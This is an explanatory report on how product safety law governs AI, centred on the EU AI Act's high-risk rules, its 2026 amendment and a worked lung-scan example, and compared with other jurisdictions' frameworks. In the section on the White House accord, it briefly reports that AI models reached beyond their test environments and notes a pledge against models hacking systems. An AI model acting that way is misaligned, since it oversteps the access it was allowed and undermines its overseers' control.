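# Transparency, explainability, conformity assessment, risk control and human control in the product safety regulation of AI

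## How product safety law came to cover AI systems

Product safety regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) uses the kind of law that already governs toys, lifts and medical devices. A company must show that its system meets certain requirements before selling it, and public authorities can order the system off the market if it proves unsafe. The European Union has gone furthest with this approach in its 2024 AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which it amended in July 2026. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart".

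Most of what product safety laws require of AI systems falls under five principles: transparency, explainability, conformity assessment, risk control and human control. Governments and expert groups recommended several of these as voluntary ethical guidelines before any legislature made them binding.

- Transparency means giving the people who use a system, inspect it or live with its results accurate information about what it is for and how well it works.
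- Explainability means being able to give reasons for a particular output in terms that a person can follow.
- Conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing, before a product goes on sale, that it meets the legal requirements.
- Risk control means finding the ways in which a system could cause harm, estimating how probable and how severe each harm is, and reducing the risk until what remains is acceptable.
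- Human control, or "human oversight" in the wording of the AI Act, means that people can monitor a system, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it.

### The product safety model

In EU product law, legislators set short "essential requirements" for the result a product must achieve and mostly leave the design to engineers. For example, a lift with powered doors must have a device that keeps the moving doors from crushing anyone. European standards bodies then write technical standards with the details a lift builder needs, such as dimensions, permitted forces and test methods.

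A manufacturer may meet the requirement without following the standard, but most have a good reason to follow it. If the European Commission, the EU's executive body, requested the standard to support a law and has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, it is a harmonised standard. A product that follows a harmonised standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities take it to meet the requirements the standard covers.

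Next the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment. It compiles technical documentation, tests the product, signs a declaration that the product complies, and attaches the letters CE. It may then sell the product in every member state. The CE mark is the manufacturer's own statement rather than an authority's award, and a simple product can carry it without any outside check. Riskier products need a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to carry out assessments. EU law offers eight standard procedures, called modules A to H. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the manufacturer works alone under module A, while the other modules involve an outside or accredited in-house body at the design stage, the production stage or both.

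National market surveillance authorities check products after they go on sale, to balance the freedom manufacturers have to vouch for their own products. The authorities can demand documents, test products bought in shops, order corrections, and have a dangerous product withdrawn from sale or recalled from its owners.

The AI Act borrowed its model from the New Legislative Framework, a set of common product rules dating from 2008. The European Commission (2025) describes the framework as a blueprint to which 30 EU legal acts conform. *EU product rules overhaul* (2025), by the law firm CMS, distinguishes the framework, which governs CE marking, conformity assessment and technical rules, from a 2019 regulation on market surveillance, which governs enforcement for non-food products. Both are now under review. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported in June that the Commission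 had grouped their revision with that of the law on standardisation in a planned "European product act". One of the Commission's stated aims is to deal with inadequate practices among notified bodies.

### What is different about AI

Product safety law works best when a manufacturer can write down in advance what a product will do. For example, an engineer who designs a pressure valve chooses the spring and can say at what pressure the valve will open, and why. An inspector can then compare the finished valve with the drawing.

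A machine-learning system has no drawing of that kind. Its developers choose a training method and data, and training adjusts a very large number of numerical values until the outputs are good enough. In a system that reads medical scans, for example, nobody writes the rule for telling a tumour from a scar. An inspector who reads the code may still not know how the system will behave on the next scan, and so has to rely much more on testing.

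It can be hard to say afterwards why an AI system produced a given output. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives this as its leading example of why AI needs rules of its own. If nobody can find out why a program turned down a job applicant, it is difficult to judge whether the applicant was treated unfairly.

Performance also depends on the data a system receives in use. Software trained on images from one make of scanner may do worse on images from another, or on patients older than those in the training data, even though its code has not changed. A valve that opens at the wrong pressure is clearly defective, but every image-reading system makes some mistakes even when it runs as designed. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counts false negatives, false positives and drift (a gradual change in performance) among the possible failures of an AI system. Wrong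 outputs are therefore a safety matter, just as a crash or a broken part is.

AI also differs from many products in its range of uses. A valve maker knows that customers will use the product as a valve, but a large language model can draft a letter, rank job applications or summarise a patient's records, and the danger depends on the use. Product law handles this variety through the intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies, but that concept is hard to apply to a model with no particular purpose. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 had no rules for such general-purpose models. As Smuha recounts, legislators added them after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the resulting law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

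Traditional product law deals mainly with injury, illness and damage to property. A program that scores exam papers or filters job applications can wrong thousands of people without physically hurting any of them, and the AI Act also covers these harms to fundamental rights.

### The structure of the AI Act

In 2018 the Commission asked an expert group for ethics guidelines and, by Smuha's account, was not planning new regulation. It changed its mind because of gaps the group found in existing law, pressure from civil society and some companies' wish for legal certainty. It published a white paper in February 2020 and a full draft of the law in April 2021, and the law came into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission wanted to protect people, and also to keep member states from each writing their own AI rules, which would have stopped companies from selling one product across the whole EU.

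Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or organisation that builds an AI system, or commissions one, and then markets it or brings it into use under its own name. The deployer is the organisation or person that uses the system professionally. For example, a software company that sells a tool for reading scans is a provider, and a hospital that uses it is a deployer. When the AI is a safety component of a larger regulated product, such as a lift, the product's manufacturer counts as the provider (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*) and is therefore responsible for both the machine and the software.

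The law's requirements depend on the risk. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and AI-based manipulation that causes harm. Chatbots and image generators are subject to disclosure duties, and most other systems face no new product requirements. High-risk systems fall between the banned practices and these less regulated systems, and they must meet the full set of requirements. A system can enter the high-risk category by two routes.

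Under the product route in Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, which regulate products such as toys, lifts, medical devices and vehicles. That law must also require a third party to assess the product's conformity.

The other route, through Article 6(2) and Annex III, depends on what people use the system for. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and biometric identification. A system with a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only tidies up work that a person has already completed. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system.

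A weakness of the product route is that the AI Act relies on the sector's own law to judge how dangerous a product is. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, argue that the resulting classification fails to take proper account of risks specific to AI. Legislators decided which toys or radio devices need an outside assessor based on older hazards, and adding a learned component does not by itself move a product into a stricter class. In the Act's defence, the arrangement lets a manufacturer avoid two separate assessments of one product, which was the Commission's aim from the white paper onwards. Whether that justifies the loss of precision depends on how often AI makes an otherwise harmless product dangerous, and no one has much data on that yet.

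Once a system is high-risk, seven articles set out what it must satisfy:

- Article 9 requires a risk management system.
- Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data that developers use to train, validate and test the system, including checks for bias.
- Article 11 requires technical documentation that shows authorities and notified bodies how the system complies.
- Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically in logs.
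- Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers information about the system, including instructions for use.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system while it is in use.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Risk control, transparency and human control each have their own article, and Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment used to check compliance with all seven requirements. Explainability has no article of its own in this part of the Act.

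### The 2026 amendment

None of those seven articles applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed both dates. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

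The legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards and official guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Under the original date, companies would have had to comply before anyone had told them in detail what the rules required.

The delay has a larger effect than the new dates suggest, because the Act generally applies to systems already on the market when the rules begin only if their design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explained that if a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the deadline, it may keep selling units of the unchanged design without new obligations under the Act. Sector law, such as the rules on medical devices, continues to apply to those units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For software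 that its provider retrains from time to time, whether the Act applies will depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

The amendment also narrowed the term "safety component", on which much of the product route depends. The original definition covered components that fulfilled a safety function or whose failure would endanger the health and safety of persons or property. The legislators thought this too vague and feared that it would classify harmless features as high-risk. They kept both criteria but added that a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A new paragraph excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation. Another excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such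 as radio interference.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 used two home heating functions to illustrate which AI systems are safety components, and the amended text leads to the same results. One system adjusts the combustion in a gas appliance to save fuel. Although its purpose is efficiency, it is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. The other learns a household's habits and decides when to turn the heating on. It is not a safety component, because its failure would only leave the house cold or raise the bill.

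So a provider cannot escape the high-risk category just by describing its product as an efficiency tool. The European Parliament and Council made this explicit in a further paragraph, under which AI whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies despite the exclusion for convenience and optimisation. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the Commission had already interpreted "safety function" in nearly the same words that the legislators later adopted. The narrowing therefore seems modest, since it mostly turned the Commission's reading into binding law. The guidelines themselves are not binding, as the Commission acknowledges in their opening part, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

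The change is larger for machinery. Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under Section B, such as vehicles and aircraft, and the substantive requirements have to come through each sector's own legislation. In July 2026 the legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B, on the ground that the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 might overlap.

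A camera system that detects a person inside a robot's working area and stops the robot remains a high-risk AI system, but its maker will find the requirements in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them there, at a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are harmonised standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. If the Commission misses its deadline, machine builders will not be subject to the full equivalent of Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act when those articles start to bind makers of lifts and toys.

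Other sectors may get more limited relief. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to identify, by 2 August 2027, cases where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as a particular requirement of the AI Act. The Commission can then limit that requirement for the products concerned, as long as overall protection does not fall.

### An example in numbers

What the requirements mean in practice is easier to see with a hypothetical product, such as software that flags chest scans on which it finds signs of lung cancer. Hospitals use it on 100,000 scans in a year, each from a different patient, and 1,000 of those patients (1%) have lung cancer.

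Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test correctly flags. The software's sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 900 of the 1,000 cancers and misses 100. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom a test correctly clears. The software's specificity is 95%, so it clears 94,050 of the 99,000 patients without cancer and raises a false alarm on the other 4,950.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
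|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Cleared | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Most of the alarms are false, even though both percentages sound high. Of the 5,850 flagged scans, 900 show cancer, which is about 15%. Healthy patients outnumber sick ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among the healthy produces more flags than the disease does. A cleared scan is far more reliable, since only about one in 940 comes from a patient with cancer. The 100 missed cancers are the most serious risk in the example, because a doctor who trusts the software may not look at those scans again.

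The software gets 94.95% of all scans right. This overall accuracy figure is nearly useless here, because a program that cleared every scan without examining it would score 99% and miss all 1,000 cancers.

The provider can reduce missed cancers by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Software of this type usually scores each scan and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

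The software is most likely a medical device in its own right under the law, since its provider sells it separately and for a medical purpose. Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I. The software is a high-risk AI system by the product route if the rules on medical devices require a notified body to assess it, as they do, with few exceptions, for all devices above the lowest-risk class. A version first sold after 2 August 2028 would then have to meet Articles 9 to 15, subject to any limits that the Commission sets for medical devices in the meantime.

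## How governance documents word the five principles

In the late 2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies published dozens of lists of principles for AI, most of them short and none enforceable. Legislators later wrote some of that wording into binding law, but many documents now in use are still voluntary.

### The voluntary lists

The expert group that advised the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. The guidelines contain seven requirements: human agency and oversight, technical robustness, data governance and privacy, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. Transparency includes explainability, and accountability includes auditability, which means that assessors can examine a system's algorithms, data and design. The group also argued that the less oversight people can exercise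 over a system, the more extensive its testing should be.

A month later, the OECD adopted the first AI standard agreed between governments, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD's members are mostly wealthy democracies, but other countries can adhere to the text too. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, now endorse the Recommendation's five principles. One of these covers transparency and explainability together.

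In 2024 the OECD revised the recommendation, partly because of generative AI. It changed "capacity for human determination" to "human agency and oversight". It added a provision that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk causing undue harm or behave in undesired ways. The OECD also expanded the text on risk management and moved it under accountability.

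The wording on explainability became more detailed but easier to avoid. Developers and users of AI should now give plain information about the data, factors and logic behind an output, but only "where feasible and useful". The 2019 text had no such condition, although it qualified the whole principle by reference to context and the state of the art.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, addressed its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mainly to its member states, which apply it voluntarily. A flyer for the recommendation lists ten principles, among them "human oversight and determination" and "transparency and explainability". The recommendation acknowledges that the principles can conflict in practice, though each is desirable in itself. It does not rank them, and recommends settling conflicts case by case, with attention to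 proportionality and human rights.

Two studies counted how often AI guidelines mentioned particular principles. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, 2019) analysed 84 documents and identified eleven principles. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2020) sorted the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. Neither study used the five principles of product safety law as its categories, so the table shows the nearest match for each.

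| Principle | Jobin and colleagues (84 documents) | Fjeld and colleagues (36 documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and explainability | "Transparency": 73 (87%) | "Transparency and explainability": 34 (94%) |
| Risk control | "Non-maleficence" (avoiding harm): 60 (71%) | "Safety and security": 29 (81%) |
| Human control | "Freedom and autonomy": 34 (40%) | "Human control of technology": 25 (69%) |
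| Conformity assessment | No category | No category |

These counts are dated, and they measure only mentions, so a guideline with one sentence on transparency scores the same as one with a chapter on it. The gap between 40% and 69% for human control probably comes from differences in the categories, since a document can support people's freedom in general without proposing that anyone be able to overrule a machine. Jobin and colleagues also found that documents using the same word often differed on what it meant, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice.

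The guidelines did mention audits and impact assessments, which Fjeld and colleagues counted under accountability, a theme in 35 of their 36 documents. An audit in this sense is a looser idea than conformity assessment, because a company doesn't have to pass the audit before selling its system.

### From the 2019 list to the AI Act

EU laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the law's purpose but create no duties. *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act repeats the expert group's seven items and describes them as "non-binding ethical principles". It explains six of them in a sentence each but lists accountability, the item that included audits, without an explanation.

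Most of the seven items on the 2019 list have a counterpart among the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Human agency and oversight corresponds to Article 14, robustness to Article 15, data governance to Article 10 and transparency to Article 13. Environmental well-being has no counterpart there. Risk management and conformity assessment were not separate items on the list. The Commission took both procedures from product law, where they were already used to approve machines.

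Recital 27 keeps a role for the expert group's list alongside the binding articles. The list should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct, and developers should reflect it in the design of AI models where possible.

The AI Act's definition of an AI system also came from a voluntary text. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, when the EU's legislators were close to a deal on the Act, and they adopted nearly the same wording. Both texts define an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".

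*Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) ranks the kinds of rule a provider has to deal with, from binding to voluntary. Binding requirements come first, followed by harmonised standards and the "common specifications" that the Commission can write itself if suitable standards are missing. Commission guidelines rank below these, followed by codes of practice and codes of conduct, and then voluntary industry standards.

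These layers share a benchmark, the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Micklitz and Sartor point out that this is the least demanding of three levels in technical law, below the "state of science and technology" and the strictest level, the "state of the science". On this reading, the company behind the lung-scan software must use methods that competent specialists generally accept, but it need not adopt a better technique that exists only in recent research papers.

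### Binding rules outside the EU

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty places duties on governments. Each state that joins must have rules that ensure adequate transparency and oversight, must provide for the assessment of risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people a way to contest decisions that significantly affect their rights. States must apply the treaty to public authorities but have more freedom in how they deal with private companies. A software company has no duty under the treaty until a state that has ratified it writes its provisions into domestic law.

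South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU model. Its "high-impact" category includes AI used in medical devices, hiring and loan decisions. Companies that provide such AI must have a risk management plan, arrange human supervision and keep records of what they have done. They must also plan how to explain the AI's results as far as technically possible. Certification is voluntary. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

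China has no single AI law, and its rules on the five principles are spread over several measures. Since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider whose public service could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. This is a state check before or around launch, but much of it concerns unlawful content. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets individuals demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and refuse such a decision if it was made by automated means alone.

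In the United States, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024. On 14 May 2026, weeks before that law was due to take effect on 30 June, the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The old law regulated "high-risk" systems, as the EU does. The new one applies to automated tools that "materially influence" what it calls consequential decisions about consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law keeps duties of transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it.

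Colorado weakened its AI rules mainly on risk control. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law removes the duty to take active steps against algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment caused by an automated system). Companies must still disclose and document their use of these systems. General discrimination laws still apply, but mostly after someone has been harmed.

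California has separate rules for the largest AI developers and for automated decisions. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers catastrophic risks from the most powerful models, such as help with building a biological weapon. Developers that exceed set thresholds for computing power and revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, release a report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

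The state's privacy agency wrote the rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027. A business that uses automated technology for a significant decision, such as whether to hire someone, must notify the people affected beforehand and, if they ask, explain the technology's logic and the outcome. In many cases it must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the result.

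These California rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A company can therefore avoid the duties to notify and explain by involving a person in this way. Colorado's phrase "materially influence" seems to cover more, since a tool can influence a decision that a person makes.

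### Frameworks that companies choose to follow

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework organises risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It also distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability, which most of the other documents do not separate. Under the framework, transparency can show what happened in a system, explainability can show how the system reached an output, and interpretability can show why it did so and what the output means to the user.

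ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assess and treat risks, consider the effects of its systems on people and keep improving its procedures. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard. The certificate covers the organisation's management and does not guarantee that a particular product reaches a given level of accuracy.

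The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the underlying duties come from the AI Act and apply either way. Until a harmonised standard exists, the Act lets providers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance, and those that decline must show compliance another way. Because of this option, it seems too strong to say of this code what Micklitz and Sartor argued about such codes before it was finished, that companies had no incentive to adopt them.

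The chapter on safety and security applies only to models capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to the public or the economy. Its eighth commitment covers who inside the company must manage that risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a provider must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

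Six American companies accepted a similar division of labour on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the two-page text has four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and use.
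- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

In the accord, the companies also promised to work to keep their models from trying to "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord creates no regulatory requirements, but Trump described it to reporters as morally binding.

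### The documents compared

In the table, "none" means that the document has no specific provision on the principle.

| Document | Does it bind? | Transparency | Explainability | Conformity assessment | Risk control | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes; high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers inform deployers | Deployers explain certain decisions on request | Providers assess systems, some with a notified body | Providers run a risk management system | Providers design for oversight; deployers assign people to it |
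| Council of Europe convention | Binds states that ratify it, once in force | States ensure adequate requirements | Not named; states ensure people have enough information to contest decisions | None | States provide for risk and impact assessment | States ensure adequate oversight |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes | Companies tell users about high-impact and generative AI | Companies plan explanations where technically possible | Voluntary certification | Companies keep a risk management plan | Companies arrange human supervision |
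| Chinese rules | Yes | Providers label AI-generated content | Individuals can demand explanations of major decisions | State security assessment for some public services | Providers act on unlawful content | Individuals can refuse major decisions made by automation alone |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Large developers publish frameworks and model reports | None | None | Large developers assess catastrophic risks | None |
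| California rules on automated decisions | Yes, from January 2027 | Businesses give notice before use | Businesses explain logic and outcome on request | None | Businesses assess privacy risks | Opt-out or human appeal in many cases |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes, from January 2027 unless delayed | Companies disclose and document their use of tools | Nearest provision: consumer rights | None | Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination removed | Nearest provision: consumer rights |
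| NIST framework | No | Organisations document systems and share information | Organisations explain and interpret outputs | None | Organisations map, measure and manage risks | Organisations define oversight processes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only by choice or contract | Organisations inform users and others | A possible objective | Certifies the organisation, not the product | Organisations assess and treat risks | Guidance only |
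| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but supports binding duties | Providers document models for authorities and other developers | None | Outside evaluators in some cases; no approval | Providers assess and reduce systemic risks | Providers treat loss of control as a risk |
| White House accord | No | Companies announce a roadmap for safety controls | None | Outside auditor; no approval | Companies monitor models and fix problems | Board committee oversees the controls |

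SB 53, the EU code and the accord, which are aimed at developers of the most powerful models, do not include explainability. They address large-scale harm, where no individual has received a decision and wants reasons for it. On human control, they address the risk that a company or society could lose control of a model, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act covers the person at the screen who can overrule an output.

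Conformity assessment is the rarest of the five principles. Among these documents, only the AI Act requires it before high-risk systems in many sectors can be sold. China's security assessment is the nearest equivalent, though it covers a narrower group of services. Elsewhere, requirements for approval before sale usually come from rules for a particular sector, such as US law on medical devices.

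### Human control in three wordings

The OECD recommendation, South Korea's AI Basic Act and the EU AI Act all provide for human control, but in very different detail.

| Document | Wording on human control |
|---|---|
| OECD recommendation | "Mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways |
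| South Korea's AI Basic Act | A company that provides high-impact AI must take measures that include human management and supervision of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, interpreting outputs, overriding them and stopping the system |

The OECD's sentence does not say who should put the mechanisms in place, and it concerns a system that has started to go wrong or might do so. Giving the hospital a way to switch off the lung-scan software would satisfy much of the wording. However, a radiologist who disagrees with the software about one patient needs the power to set aside that single output while the system runs normally.

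The Korean duty is legally binding, and it is clear who must comply. But the phrase doesn't specify whether one supervisor would be enough for a whole hospital, or what that supervisor must be able to do. The Act leaves such details to government decrees and guidelines, so a binding text can be less specific than a voluntary one.

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, including disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation" and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

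The EU wording still leaves plenty of room for judgement. Providers must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate" and build measures into the system "when technically feasible". The OECD's text has similar qualifiers, but under the AI Act an authority can disagree with the provider about what was appropriate, and a court can decide the matter.

### What a legal duty adds

A principle such as "people should be able to control AI" becomes a legal duty when a law specifies who must act, by when, what evidence they must produce and what happens if they fail.

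Under the AI Act, the company that makes the lung-scan software must design it for human oversight before placing it on the market, and the hospital must assign suitable people to oversee it. The company must describe the oversight measures in its technical documentation, which a notified body examines before sale and an authority can demand later. If the radiologists have no practical way to set aside a flag, the authority can compare the product with the documentation to see whether the company designed it badly or described it falsely.

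The White House accord has acquired some of these features since September. Its original text had no dates. In early December the companies agreed on a timetable with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
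| 31 January 2027 | Apply minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The accord specifies who should act and by when, which most ethics guidelines do not. But a company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges are also voluntary, and the accord sets no fine for missing a date.

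Article 99 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers. A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The maximum fine for supplying false or incomplete information to authorities or notified bodies is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional and what the company did to limit the harm.

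Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts. In July 2026 the legislators extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above the usual size limits, except in fines for banned practices. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching its duties as a provider fell from €15 million to €3 million.

These fines apply to breaches of the obligations of providers, importers, distributors, deployers and notified bodies, and of the disclosure duties for chatbots and generated content. They do not cover Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Member states must still set penalties for every infringement of the Act, so they can set one for breaches of Article 86, but the amount could differ from country to country.

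## Transparency: who must be told what

The AI Act spreads its transparency duties over several articles, each covering a different audience. Authorities and notified bodies can see almost everything, and the organisations that use a system receive instructions. People affected by a system get a short notice in some cases, and the public gets a database entry and some labels.

### Documentation and logs for authorities

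Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before selling a high-risk system and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. For the lung-scan software, the file would include:

- a general description of the product, with its intended purpose, versions, hardware, user interface and instructions for use
- an account of how the company built it, including the main design choices, where the training scans came from and how doctors labelled them
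- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible
- the software's known limits, including its accuracy for particular groups of patients
- the reasons why the chosen performance measures suit the product
- the risk management system, later changes, the standards applied, the declaration of conformity and the plan for post-market monitoring

The provider must keep the file for ten years after the product goes on sale. Because the scan software is also a medical device, the provider can compile one file for both laws.

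The July 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps supply the same elements on a simplified form. The Commission must design the form and notified bodies must accept it, so how much detail smaller companies can leave out will depend on what the form requires. The amendment also changed how equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents under the Act. They now ask the market surveillance authority, which gets the documents from the company if necessary.

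Technical documentation mostly describes a system as its maker understood it before sale, so an investigator needs logs to find out what the system did afterwards. Article 12, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and help the deployer monitor the system in operation.

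The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police list. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other systems must work out for themselves which events to log.

A sensible log for the scan software would record the software version, the score it gave each scan, the threshold in use, and whether the radiologist accepted the flag. The software normally flags 5.85% of scans. If the log shows that share rising to 9% in the month after a hospital installs a new scanner, the hospital has a reason to investigate. Finding missed cancers would also require someone to link the log to later diagnoses.

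The law firm Taylor Wessing gives the minimum period for keeping logs as six months, but a tumour that the software missed in January may not be discovered until the following winter. Unless other law requires a longer period, the hospital could have deleted the logs by then.

*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft logging standard prEN 18229-1 from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, went to national members for comment in May 2026. It defines what counts as an event and ties its general requirements to levels of traceability. Separate clauses cover events that point to hazardous situations, possible substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by the deployer. The draft would also require providers to keep reassessing which events to log, and it includes clauses on storage, protection and privacy.

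The draft also depends on three other documents, covering quality management, risk management and the technical side of logging, that were still unfinished in May. Providers that follow the draft get no presumption of conformity until CEN and CENELEC adopt a final version and the Commission cites it.

### Instructions for deployers

A hospital receives the instructions for use, not the technical documentation. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. The table lists the minimum contents in Article 13(3), as given on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, with an invented entry for the scan software beside each.

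| Item | What the instructions must contain | Scan software |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Identity and contact details of the provider and any authorised representative | Company name, address and support line |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Flagging suspected lung cancer for a radiologist |
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them | 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity, less on blurred scans |
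| (b)(iii) | Circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Radiologists stop reading unflagged scans |
| (b)(iv) | Where applicable, features that help to explain an output | An outline around the suspicious area |
| (b)(v) | When appropriate, performance for specific groups | Results by age |
| (b)(vi) | When appropriate, specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the data sets | Accepted scanners and image settings |
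| (b)(vii) | Where applicable, information for interpreting the output | About 15% of flagged patients have cancer |
| (c) | Changes the provider planned at the initial conformity assessment | Yearly retraining within stated limits |
| (d) | Human oversight measures | A button for dismissing a flag |
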